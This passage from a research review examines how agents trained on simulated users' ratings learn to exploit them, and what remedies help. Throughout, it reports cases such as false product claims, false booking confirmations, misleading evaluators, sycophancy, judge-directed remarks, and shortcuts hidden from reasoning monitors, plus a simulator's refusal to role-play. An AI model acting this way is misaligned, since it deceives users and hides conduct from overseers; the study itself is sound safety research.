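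In one study, a chatbot advised a shopper who needed a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see a table of the products' features. In training, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the shopper, decided what to buy, and chose which of two conversations it preferred. One version of the chatbot learned from preferences given right after the conversation, and another from preferences given after the shopper had found out whether the purchase met the requirement. In simulation, training on immediate preferences raised satisfaction while the shopper's purchases got worse. In a published example, a chatbot trained this way told the shopper that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

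Liang and colleagues then tested both versions with 200 people, assigning half to each. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement and had the option to return it. Everyone gave a second rating. The utility score is −1 for a purchase that lacks the required feature, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

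| Measure | Trained on immediate preferences | Trained on preferences after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the outcome, although one chatbot was leading many of them to a bad purchase. This is good evidence that a deception learned from a simulated user can work on people when they lack the same information as the simulated user. It also supports the prediction that real travellers would accept a false booking confirmation.

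The test did not include an untrained chatbot, so it can't show how much of the difference came from one version getting worse and how much from the other getting better. It covered only ten shopping scenarios, and the purchases were imaginary. The chatbot's answers were written in advance, so it could not adapt to a buyer who seemed especially trusting. The results apply to false claims about hidden facts, not to the targeting of susceptible users.

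### Wrong answers that people approved

In an earlier paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested a related question without simulated conversation. They trained models against automatic stand-ins for human evaluators, then asked people to check the models' work.

In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long text and argue for its choice. One version was trained with a reward model built from human verdicts on such arguments, and another with a general reward model built from votes on a public website where people compare chatbots. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues first watched how people check code and found that they usually write two or three simple tests. Wen and colleagues therefore set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests in the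 collection and 0 otherwise. This crude reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63 respectively.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether the model that produced an output had been through this training.

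| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward, people judging the trained model's answers did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes for both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that often passed every test the evaluators thought of, even though it had no access to those tests.

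A later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, disputes how these models came to mislead people. (Carroll also worked on the booking experiments.) The critique found that the training code cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer, and that the reward models never saw the story. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could earn reward mainly by sounding correct.

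Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer Llama model and the complete stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but they didn't see the original rise in reward and fall in accuracy. The original result may have depended on the older model or on other details of the setup. Chandna's team did not repeat the other two settings or the tests with people. Wen's team replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation, but their paper doesn't mention that the stories were cut.

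The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training on human feedback makes models misleading. It weakens less the finding that an exploit learned from a stand-in can work on people, because it doesn't challenge the human verdicts. A booking customer who can't see the reservation system is in much the same position as a reward model that isn't given the story. Wen's readers were not much better off, because the text they had averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which few people can read in three minutes.

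Williams and colleagues call Wen's results a conservative estimate of what training on users' own ratings would do, because paid evaluators are harder to target. But the estimate may not be conservative if cut-off stories inflated the effects.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case in a widely used product comes from ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

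OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more detailed and cautious account. The update had included changes to memory, newer data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said the ratings had "likely" amplified the shift, because user ratings can favour agreeable answers. Memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

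This is an early assessment by the company responsible, which attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes. OpenAI did not report training the same update without the thumbs ratings, which would have isolated their effect. The case is consistent with feedback gaming but doesn't prove that user ratings caused the sycophancy. Because the ratings came from real people, the case also provides no evidence about flaws that only simulated users have.

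Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' reaction. Testing with real people does not expose flattery if it measures only whether they are pleased. The same caution applies to the 58.1% in Suh and colleagues' study, although participants there mostly praised the assistant for being natural and attentive to context.

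A controlled experiment supports the weakest part of OpenAI's explanation, that people reward agreement even when it does them no good. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some used a version set up to side with the user about as often as commercial models did, and the others used a less agreeable one. The first group rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. On seven-point scales, they also rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

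The effect changed little when the researchers accounted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, so it was not limited to unusually gullible people. Training on real ratings is therefore more likely to produce mild flattery than the extreme encouragement seen in the therapy experiments. But the researchers chose the chatbot's behaviour, so although the experiment showed what people reward, it did not test what a model would learn from those rewards.

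### The experiment nobody has run

No study has yet trained an agent on a gameable simulated user and then measured whether the agent manipulates real, vulnerable people. Williams and colleagues were put off by the cost of repeated training with real users. Training the agent entirely in simulation and testing only the finished version with people, as Liang and colleagues did, would be much cheaper.

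Researchers still cannot ethically let a chatbot that recommends methamphetamine talk to people recovering from addiction. Researchers who study human participants take precautions that would hide manipulation. Suh and colleagues passed every reply through a moderation filter and replaced any that it flagged. In a study of manipulation, this would remove the most harmful replies. Cheng, Lee and colleagues kept to fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing people. Participants also have to give informed consent, and someone who has just read a warning about manipulative chatbots is likely to be harder to manipulate.

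Sample size is a further obstacle. If 2% of people are gameable, a random sample the size of Suh and colleagues' would include about six of them, and one the size of Liang's would include about four. Even the 800 people who discussed their own conflicts would include only about 16. A study of targeting would have to recruit thousands of people or seek out the vulnerable ones, which would make the ethical problem worse.

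False booking confirmations are easier to test safely on real people than therapy advice is. Participants could ask an agent to make a pretend booking, rate the service, and learn a few minutes later that the confirmation was false. This would show how often people believe the lie and how highly they rate the service. A similar study would not work for the therapy experiments, because how healthy volunteers react to advice about drugs reveals little about how someone with an addiction would respond.

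## Remedies that change the simulated user

Developers can try to prevent exploitation by changing the simulated users that an agent trains on. They can make those users more varied, stricter, or more like real people, and they can keep one out of training to check the agent's progress.

### Variety and ensembles

An agent gains less from exploiting a simulator's patterns of behaviour if it rarely meets the same ones twice. Developers can vary these patterns by raising the simulator's temperature, which helped in *LOGIGEN*, or by giving it different personas. But the same language model still writes every message, so the agent can go on exploiting whatever the personas have in common. Personas can also add new quirks. According to *MIMESIS*, the 2026 benchmark RealUserSim found that handwritten character instructions lead to exaggerated behaviour that varies with the model playing the user.

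A simulator ensemble uses several different simulators together in training. Yajiao Liu and colleagues proposed this approach for dialogue systems in *One Cannot Stand for Everyone!* (2023).

An ensemble of simulators is less useful when its members share flaws, as is a set of test simulators. Suppose each of five simulators has an independent 30% chance of a particular flaw. The chance that all five have it is then 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If there is also a 20% chance that a common origin, such as similar training data, gives all five the flaw, that chance rises to about 20%.

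How the developer combines the scores matters too. In the booking example, an honest report scores 3. Suppose a false confirmation scores 9 with a flawed simulator and 1 with a sound one. The table applies the earlier training formula with β = 1, so false confirmations start at 1% of replies. The shares are averages over all the ways the flaws could be distributed among the simulators.

| Score used in training | Flawed simulators needed for the lie to win | Chance that the lie wins, independent flaws | Share of lies after training, independent flaws | Share of lies after training, possible common origin |
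|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 1 of 1 | 30% | 24% | 24% |
| Average of five | 2 of 5 | 47% | 5% | 17% |
| Median of five | 3 of 5 | 16% | 13% | 17% |
| Average minus standard deviation | 4 of 5 | 3% | 0.4% | 16% |
| Lowest of five | 5 of 5 | 0.24% | 0.3% | 16% |

(In the last column, each simulator still has a 30% chance of the flaw overall.)

Averaging the scores of five simulators lets the lie beat the honest report more often than a single simulator does, because two flawed simulators are enough for it to win. But it usually wins by a small margin, so training increases lying much less. Taking the lowest score instead nearly eliminates the lie if the simulators' flaws are independent. If the flaws may have a common origin, the choice between averaging and taking the lowest score hardly matters.

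This example leaves out that simulators can also underrate good replies. When the lowest score is used, one simulator that does this is enough to set the score. If each of the five simulators has an independent 30% chance of wrongly marking down an honest report, at least one will do so 83% of the time.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared ways to combine the scores from ensembles of five reward models. Taking the lowest score did worse than using the average, the median or the average minus the standard deviation.

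To test how much a common origin matters, they also trained five language models from scratch, identical except for the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the sample of text it learns from. They built five reward models from each, and all 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when they used one reward model to pick the best of several replies, reward models built from a different language model scored that choice markedly lower. Those built from the same language model shared more of the overestimate.

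Ensembles beat single reward models, and they worked better when each member came from a different original model. Some exploits still fooled all five members. Summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote too little, those trained for general quality wrote too much, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. (Larger language models, not people, judged the results.)

*UMM-RM* (2025) reviews later work that made ensembles need less computation, for instance by giving one shared model several scoring layers. Ensembles resisted reward hacking better when each member had its own small set of added weights than when members differed only in the scoring layer. By analogy, five personas on one chat model probably make a weak ensemble. Models from five companies should do better, although all of them have learned to be helpful assistants.

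Five reward models can score the same finished reply, but five simulated users will each produce a different conversation. To use the lowest score, the developer must therefore run every opening with all five. Picking one simulator at random for each conversation takes less compute, but it amounts to averaging their scores instead of using the lowest.

The agent may also learn to tell the simulators apart by their style. It can then lie only to the ones that believe it, much as the therapy agents encouraged harmful habits only in gameable users. In the example, the lie would make up 24% of replies on average, the same as with no ensemble.

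### Held-out simulators

The developer does not train the agent on the held-out simulator, but runs the swap test with it at intervals. If the held-out score starts to fall, the developer can stop training or go back to the version of the agent that scored best.

There is little direct evidence on how well this works with simulated users. Kreyssig and colleagues chose two of their restaurant agents this way, but the gains with people were small enough to be due to chance.

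Reward models offer a larger precedent. As Eisenstein and colleagues recount, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate parts of their human comparisons, then used one to train an assistant and the other to measure its quality. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the assistant moved away from its starting point. The two reward models started from base models with the same pretraining data, so they probably shared some errors, and the gap may understate the reward hacking.

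Disagreement between scorers can also be a warning sign. Eisenstein and colleagues found that their reward models agreed less on how to rank an agent's replies as training went on, especially when the penalty for drifting was small. A developer with several simulators could watch for a similar drop in agreement. Continued agreement would be only weak evidence that the agent isn't exploiting the simulators, as would passing a swap test.

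A held-out simulator becomes less reliable the more often the developer uses it to make choices, partly because of chance. Suppose 20 versions of an agent all succeed half the time, and the developer tests each in 600 conversations. Each measured success rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, and the highest-scoring version will look nearly four points better than it is.

Testing with more conversations reduces this error but does not stop the developer from selecting for the held-out simulator's flaws. Some versions of the agent may have picked up a phrase that this simulator overrates. The developer will tend to keep those versions, and may do so again after each change to the prompts, data or training settings. After enough rounds, the agent will suit the held-out simulator's quirks despite never having trained on it. The usual precaution in machine learning is to save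 a final test, which here would be another simulator that the developer uses only once, after making every other choice.

### Users who withhold information

A stricter simulated user can remove an exploit directly, as Deng and colleagues found with vague questions. But one that never reveals a necessary detail also teaches the agent that good questions are useless. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim et al., 2025) addresses this problem. According to *MIMESIS*, its simulated users behave in four difficult ways but still provide the information the agent needs to finish the task.

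Deng's customer responds to what the agent asks. In *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) built a simulated user that also responds to how the agent behaves. They designed it to test chatbots that offer emotional companionship. Such a chatbot can score well with an ordinary simulator just by asking many questions, because the simulator tells it everything.

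The new simulator has a list of things it might say, sorted into surface facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities. Five gates determine how much of the list it may use:

1. The opening gate is always open.
2. The next requires a relevant open question, or a topic that continues naturally.
3. For the user to feel heard, the chatbot must accurately name or reflect a feeling without judging it or overriding it with advice.
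4. For the user to feel safe, the chatbot must keep this up for at least two exchanges in a row.
5. To earn deep trust, it must also respond to a disclosed feeling without changing the subject or lecturing.

The simulated user can share feelings from the third gate and deep vulnerabilities from the fifth, but may still choose to keep quiet. The chatbot cannot skip the higher gates. If it judges the user or touches on a sensitive subject, the user falls back one gate and becomes guarded about the subject.

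To teach a simulator this behaviour, Liu and colleagues generated conversations in which a language model sorted each chatbot reply into one of eight classes and the gates moved according to fixed rules. They used 100 invented characters to test how much the simulator's openness depended on the chatbot. Their measure is 1 if every character gets beyond surface facts with a good chatbot but not with one that touches sore points, and 0 if the chatbot's behaviour makes no difference on average. In English, a large model without this training scored 0.14 and the trained simulator scored 0.68.

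Generated conversations were essential to this. In a Chinese comparison, a simulator trained only on real conversations scored 0.08, while one trained only on generated conversations scored 0.61. Raters judged the chatbots good in only 2.28% of the real conversations, so those conversations rarely showed how users respond to a good listener. A simulator trained on recorded conversations cannot easily learn how people react to an agent better than the recorded ones.

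The gates describe real people less accurately. In 999 real conversations, deep disclosures came more often after a gate had opened. But once separate judge calls assessed the user and the chatbot, how quickly the gates opened did not reliably predict how much a person eventually revealed.

Liu and colleagues did not train a chatbot on this simulator, so it is unknown whether the gates prevent exploitation. A chatbot might learn to exploit the gates themselves, for example by using a stock phrase about how hard something must be to open the third gate, whether or not it had understood the problem.

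### Users who resist pressure

Many simulated customers give in as soon as the agent refuses a request. In *UserLM-R1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator to resist a manipulative agent. The simulator, developed at the Chinese company Meituan, reasons before each message about what the agent is trying to do and updates its own levels of trust and patience. Its training rewards it for recognising traps and answering them with counterarguments.

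The researchers tested it on 220 high-pressure examples based on 11 tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to money already spent. GPT-4o scored the larger version 74.5 for strategy and DeepSeek-R1 57.2. Human evaluators also preferred the larger version's replies to DeepSeek-R1's in most of these examples, but they were about evenly split in ordinary conversations.

Zhang and colleagues then trained sales and hiring agents with either UserLM-R1 or DeepSeek-R1 playing the user. They report that agents trained with UserLM-R1 performed better, especially with assertive shoppers on a budget and with demanding experts. They compared how well the agents did their jobs, not how honest they were. An agent that has learned to win over a resistant user may also be more persuasive with an ordinary one.

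Strictness can encourage the agent to lie if the simulated user demands something it cannot check, as the stubborn judge in the Old Bailey experiment did. A strict user is safer when it judges something visible in the conversation, such as whether a question is specific.

### MIMESIS

Developers can try to learn difficult behaviour from people instead of writing rules for it. *MIMESIS*, from Meta and two universities, is the most thoroughly tested attempt. It first measures how far ordinary simulators are from real users. On τ-bench tasks, the same GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people but in 82.4% to 84.4% when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer. When two small untrained models played the customer, its success rate was about 15 and 16 points lower than with real people.

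The researchers trained the simulator in three stages. They first trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to predict the human side of conversations, using 21.2 million examples. They then taught the simulator to write a private thought before each message, using 2,155 conversations in which people had recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 24 tasks to teach it, among other things, the 13 awkward habits mentioned earlier, which they had found in the same conversations. The most common habit by far was judging an answer by a standard the user had never stated.

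The reward for showing a habit is

(2 × shown + 1.5 × timing + 1 × naturalness + 0.5 × consistency) / 5

where a judge model scores each part. A third of these practice conversations assigned no habit, so that the simulator would not become difficult with everyone.

The 9-billion-parameter version of the simulator matched the difficulty of working with people much more closely than GPT-5.5 did. For tasks grouped by difficulty, the agent's success rate with the simulator differed from its rate with people by an average of 6.9 percentage points, compared with 18.8 when GPT-5.5 played the customer.

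To find out whether this makes a better training partner, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen agent for 100 steps with either GPT-5.5 or MIMESIS as the user. They tested it in the eight environments from *UserRL*, three of which it had not trained in, with nine user models that had played no part in its training. In a further run, a coaching model read the simulator's private thoughts and next message, then wrote a note on how the agent could have replied better. Training gave more weight to the parts of the agent's reply that fitted the note. The overall scores were:

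| User in the test | Untrained agent | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS | Trained with MIMESIS and coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 19.4 | 26.9 | 31.1 | 32.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.1 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 29.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 26.5 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.5 | 26.3 | 30.9 | 31.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.1 | 24.5 | 28.2 | 29.9 |
| Ditto-8B | 19.5 | 27.6 | 29.8 | 32.1 |
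| Osim-8B | 19.8 | 25.7 | 29.3 | 29.7 |
| HumanLM-8B | 18.4 | 27.0 | 30.7 | 32.5 |
| Sotopia-7B | 19.1 | 24.7 | 29.0 | 31.4 |
| Average | 18.5 | 26.1 | 29.5 | 31.1 |

The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine users, including GPT-5.6, which comes from the same family as the rival training simulator. This is good evidence that the agent's gains don't depend on quirks of MIMESIS.

The result is weaker evidence that a realistic user caused the gains. One of the largest gains, about 14 points on average, came in the *UserRL* puzzle about a hidden number rule, which involves no simulated user. On the customer-service tasks, where a realistic customer should matter most, the average success rate rose only from 14.1% to 15.6%. Some of the difference may therefore come from ordinary variation between training runs.

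Claude Opus 5 scored low partly because it refused to play its part in the persuasion tasks. It refused in all 672 turns checked, and the program recorded a reward of zero whatever the agent had said. If a simulator behaved like this during training, the agent would learn nothing from those conversations.

Nobody has tested these agents with people, and *MIMESIS* acknowledges that the nine user models may share biases. It also warns that rewarding task success can encourage manipulation, which its tests do not measure. The coaching gives the agent detailed feedback on what the simulated user was privately thinking, which should help the agent learn to serve people but could also help it learn to manipulate them.

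The simulator can also exaggerate its character. In one τ-bench task, the customer is a private person who wants a cheaper desk lamp. The real participant asked why the agent needed his name and postcode, then gave them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave them immediately. The larger MIMESIS model kept refusing and asked to be transferred to someone else. An agent trained on many such customers might learn to give up on people who only want an explanation.

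### A simulated student for a chess tutor

A different learned simulator had encouraging results in a human test. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated students on the records of many real learners, then adapted copies to individuals. The chess version adapted to individual players predicted the player's actual move 51.5% of the time, compared with 23.2% for GPT-5.4 with the player's history in its prompt.

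They then used a simulated student not tied to any one player to train a chess tutor. The tutor sees a real player's bad move and explains what was wrong. The simulated student then chooses a new move, and the tutor earns a reward if a chess program rates it above the old one. They trained another copy of the tutor with GPT-5.4 as the student. Eight competitive players rated the explanations without knowing which tutor had written them.

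| Tutor | Explanations without a misleading error | Teaching quality (1–5) | Fit to the student (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

Training with GPT-5.4 may have made the tutor slightly less accurate, but the gap is only three of the 74 ratings. StudentSim's advantage is much larger, but its reward included two parts that the GPT-5.4 condition lacked. One penalized explanations that misdescribed the board, and the other scored how well explanations followed the intended teaching style. These correspond closely to the two measures on which the tutor improved most. Yang and colleagues argue that they could include these parts only because they could read their own simulator's internal states, which a closed model does not expose. That is a practical advantage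 of an open simulator, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from the benefit of a more realistic student.

The simulated student may also not learn as a real one would. StudentSim's other main measure is how often the student switches to the correct answer after guidance, and the chess version does so 90.7% of the time. Yang and colleagues count a higher rate as better but do not compare it with how often real players switch. If real students are slower to learn, a tutor trained on this one may learn to rely on a single explanation.

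### Exploits in the simulator's own training

A learned simulator can exploit its own reward, so MIMESIS loses half of its reward when it describes a habit instead of showing it. At the start of reinforcement learning, the larger model did this in 41% of practice conversations, for instance by announcing that it would now act as a frustrated customer. The announcements had largely disappeared after 50 steps.

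*ODYSSIM* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University project to train general simulators of human behaviour, describes two further cases. In one task, a judge model scored conversations between simulated people on several qualities, including their relationship. The simulator learned to insert remarks aimed at the judge, such as a claim that the relationship score should be perfect. The researchers added a second model to detect and penalise these remarks, and the detected rate fell from between 20% and 25% to nearly zero. That figure excludes any remarks the detector missed.

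In another task, the judge subtracted points for each mistake. The simulator learned to say very little, since a reply like "I'm fine" contains almost nothing to mark wrong. Zhou and colleagues switched to a broader set of scoring criteria and rewarded replies that matched the real person's in length and wording, and the short replies went away.

If researchers miss an exploit like this, it stays in the finished simulator. A simulated customer that says "I'm fine" to everything would teach an agent little about asking questions and give it no reason to admit a mistake.

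### Realistic weaknesses

An agent can still exploit a simulator that imitates people perfectly, because people sometimes accept false claims. *MIMESIS* gives a small example from a recorded conversation with someone learning English. The assistant said it had added missing commas, but its corrected sentences did not contain them. The learner thanked it and moved on. The MIMESIS simulator, which was trained to imitate users, also accepted the explanation. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, playing the same learner, all pointed out that something was wrong.

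MIMESIS was more realistic than the other simulators, but on this point it would be worse for training. If the reward depended on its satisfaction, an agent could learn that confident false corrections are acceptable, and it would then make them with real learners too. The less realistic simulators would have objected to the same reply.

Developers could combine the two by making a simulated user as vague and impatient as a real person but better at noticing mistakes. That would help when the mistake is visible in the conversation, as the missing commas were, but it would not help the traveller to Denver, because nothing in the agent's message shows that the booking does not exist.

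## Remedies that change the reward or the training data

Developers can also change what the agent learns from the conversation without changing the simulated user. They can add or remove training examples, or reward something other than the user's opinion.

### Adding safety data

Williams and colleagues first tried to preserve the agent's safety training. In every round they mixed in examples from public datasets in which people had marked the better of two replies. They split each pair into one good and one bad example, as KTO requires. In the therapy setting this reduced the harmful encouragement only slightly, even when the added examples made up 75% of the training data. Switching to a safety dataset hardly helped.

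The agent's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks improved anyway, probably because the two kinds of data barely conflict. The safety examples make harmful answers to ordinary requests less likely, while the simulated ratings make harmful answers more likely for users with notes like Pedro's. A model can fit both by treating those users differently, and the benchmarks test only ordinary requests. Williams and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that agents learned to harm only some users.

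A developer who added safety data and then checked the benchmarks would therefore see an improvement and might release a harmful agent. Williams and colleagues expect developers to add such data anyway, because other training tends to make a model less safe.

### Filtering out harmful conversations

Their second remedy was a veto model, a language model that screens conversations and removes harmful ones from the training data. They used GPT-4o-mini in four ways:

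- A general prompt asked whether the agent's behaviour was harmful, and the program discarded the conversation if it was.
- A longer prompt gave the veto model a list of principles to apply.
- The veto model rated harm from 1 to 5, and the program discarded anything above 2.
- The general prompt returned, but flagged conversations became bad examples for training to discourage.

Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions was clearly the best. The benefits of the five-point scale and the bad examples were not additive when the two were combined.

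In the therapy and political settings, the filter worked fairly well. The conversations that passed were much less harmful than the agent's average output, yet the agent still learned to produce harmful replies consistently. Williams and colleagues conclude that borderline conversations were enough to teach it this. A slightly indulgent answer about gambling passes the filter and gets a good rating, so training makes the agent more indulgent. Its next answers may be bad enough for the filter to discard, but discarding them does not reverse what the agent has learned.

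In the booking setting, the filter stopped the agent from learning to falsely claim that a booking had succeeded, but the agent learned to talk customers out of booking instead. The veto model could see the failed tool call, and its prompt listed hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. It still struggled to recognise discouragement, which can consist entirely of reasonable questions about the weather or the price.

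An example with invented scores shows why one tactic replaces the other. Suppose that after a failed booking an honest report scores 3, discouragement 6 and a false confirmation 9, and that the untrained agent uses each of the two dishonest tactics 1% of the time. Under the earlier training formula with β = 1, false confirmations rise to 77% of replies and discouragement to only 4%. If a veto model removes every false confirmation, discouragement rises to 17%, because it scores higher than honesty and the only tactic that scored higher still is gone. A second cycle that penalises distance only from the latest policy raises discouragement to 80%.

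A prompt that also described discouragement might have caught it, but the developer would have to think of each tactic in advance. Discouragement may also be harder to notice after release than false confirmations, because customers eventually find out that a confirmation was false but may never suspect anything if they gave up the trip.

### Penalising what the model writes in its reasoning

A Google training run produced a similar shift from visible to hidden behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

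The run did not involve a gameable simulated user, so its figures can't be used to predict what would happen to a booking agent. The comparison is still useful because the veto model evaluated the agent's conduct, though it missed subtle misconduct, while Google's penalty acted on the written reasoning, which is mainly useful as evidence about conduct.

The therapy agent stated in its scratchpad that it planned to leave out the dangers of methamphetamine. The scratchpad was informative partly because training had never put pressure on its contents. If a developer penalised such plans, the agent might still omit the dangers but not write down the plan. Using the scratchpad to decide when to stop training, or which conversations to read, puts much less pressure on its contents, though repeatedly choosing between versions of an agent on this basis would restore some of that pressure.

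### Checking the result instead of the user's opinion

Developers can also take the user's opinion out of the reward. If the reward depends on a database check like τ-bench's, an agent that falsely confirms a booking gets no reward, however satisfied the customer is. An agent that discourages the customer from booking also gets no reward if the booking was possible, because the database then lacks a booking it should contain.

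Zeng and colleagues turned this all-or-nothing check into a running score:

progress = 1 − (records that differ from the target now / records that differed at the start)

If a task requires four new records, each correct one adds 0.25 to progress. Progress cannot fall below zero, and the comparison ignores technical details such as timestamps. An action that undoes progress or breaks a rule counts against that step, even if the agent later repairs the mistake and the conversation succeeds.

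The database also enforces business rules. In the corporate travel example, a flight costing more than $1,000 needs a manager's approval before the agent can issue a ticket, and the database rejects attempts to skip this step. The company's rules also require the agent to summarise each change and get a "yes" from the customer. A database cannot check that, because the customer's answer is in the conversation.

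Database checks also cannot distinguish an honest agent from a lying one when a task cannot be completed. In Williams and colleagues' experiment the booking tool always failed, so an honest report and a false confirmation would leave the same database. Both would score zero if the task required a booking, and both would pass if the correct result was no booking. The check removes the reward for lying but does not penalise it, so an agent that already lies has no reason to stop. Developers would need a second check that compares the agent's claims with the database. This is fairly simple for a statement such as "your table is booked" and much harder for a misleading hint.

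The check also does not stop an agent from drawing hints out of the simulated customer, as Zeng and colleagues suspected their agent had done, so the strict simulators described earlier are still needed.

Preparing tasks with a definite correct result takes the most work. Zeng and colleagues automated this by having language models write the rules, databases and tasks, producing about 20,000 tasks in more than 2,000 environments. Nothing comparable exists for emotional support, where no record shows whether a conversation helped.

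### Blocking leaked answers

Tutoring lies between these cases, because a program can check the student's answer but not whether the student learned anything. Earlier tutors gave away solutions because the simulated student took the test with the tutor's words still visible. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) tests the student after the conversation on a variant of the problem with different numbers or a new story. Everything the tutor said is hidden during the test, so the student can use only what it wrote itself.

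The reward is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

learning gain = (success rate after − success rate before) / (1 − success rate before)

A student who solved the variant 40% of the time before the conversation and 55% afterwards has a gain of 0.25. A judge model then checks whether everything the tutor said was correct and whether the tutor gave away the solution, or so much of it that only trivial work remained. If the tutor fails either check, it gets a fixed penalty instead of its learning gain, so a large gain can't make up for giving away the solution. A large enough success could do so for the earlier tutors, because their penalty was subtracted from the student's success.

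Macina and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time when training a 4-billion-parameter tutor:

| Training | Learning gain | Conversations with the solution handed over | Wins against a human teacher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Test on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

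(The 13% is unreliable because 40% of that tutor's conversations were cut off. A reward model, not people, decided the wins.)

The new test was supposed to remove any benefit from telling the student the answer. The tutor with no gates gained nothing by telling, but it still gave away solutions in 61% of conversations. The simulated student learned about equally well whether it worked out a solution or copied one, so the reward didn't discourage this. The false confirmation that leaves the database unchanged poses the same problem, because training won't remove a bad habit that doesn't affect the reward.

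The gates penalized leaks but did not eliminate them. The judge used in training and the judge that counted leaks afterwards came from different model families, so some of the remaining 31% may be replies that the training judge would have accepted. The tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had trained with a leak penalty shows how much the choice of test matters. Under the new test, it gave away solutions in 83% of conversations, compared with 93% for the model it started from. The gates also did not improve every model. A 27-billion-parameter tutor leaked in 9% of conversations both before and after training.

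Rewarding a single conversation also eliminated the tutor's invitations to work independently, because their benefits come after the test. Requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of the tutor's moves, which is encouraging. Macina and colleagues ran each version only once and did not test the tutors with real students.

### Ratings given after the consequences

The test with human buyers described earlier compared chatbots trained on satisfaction ratings given before the outcome of a purchase with chatbots trained on ratings given after it. Liang and colleagues call the second method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After the simulated shopper decides what to buy, another model, or the same one in a different role, simulates what happens next, such as the shopper discovering that the television lacks 8K resolution. The shopper rates the conversation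 only after this simulation.

A rating given immediately depends on the shopper's expectations, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by lying. The later rating depends on the simulated outcome. The model that produces this outcome does not need to see the conversation, so the chatbot's false claims cannot influence the outcome directly.

In simulation, Liang and colleagues trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning and scored both satisfaction and real usefulness on scales whose maximum is 1 and minimum −1:

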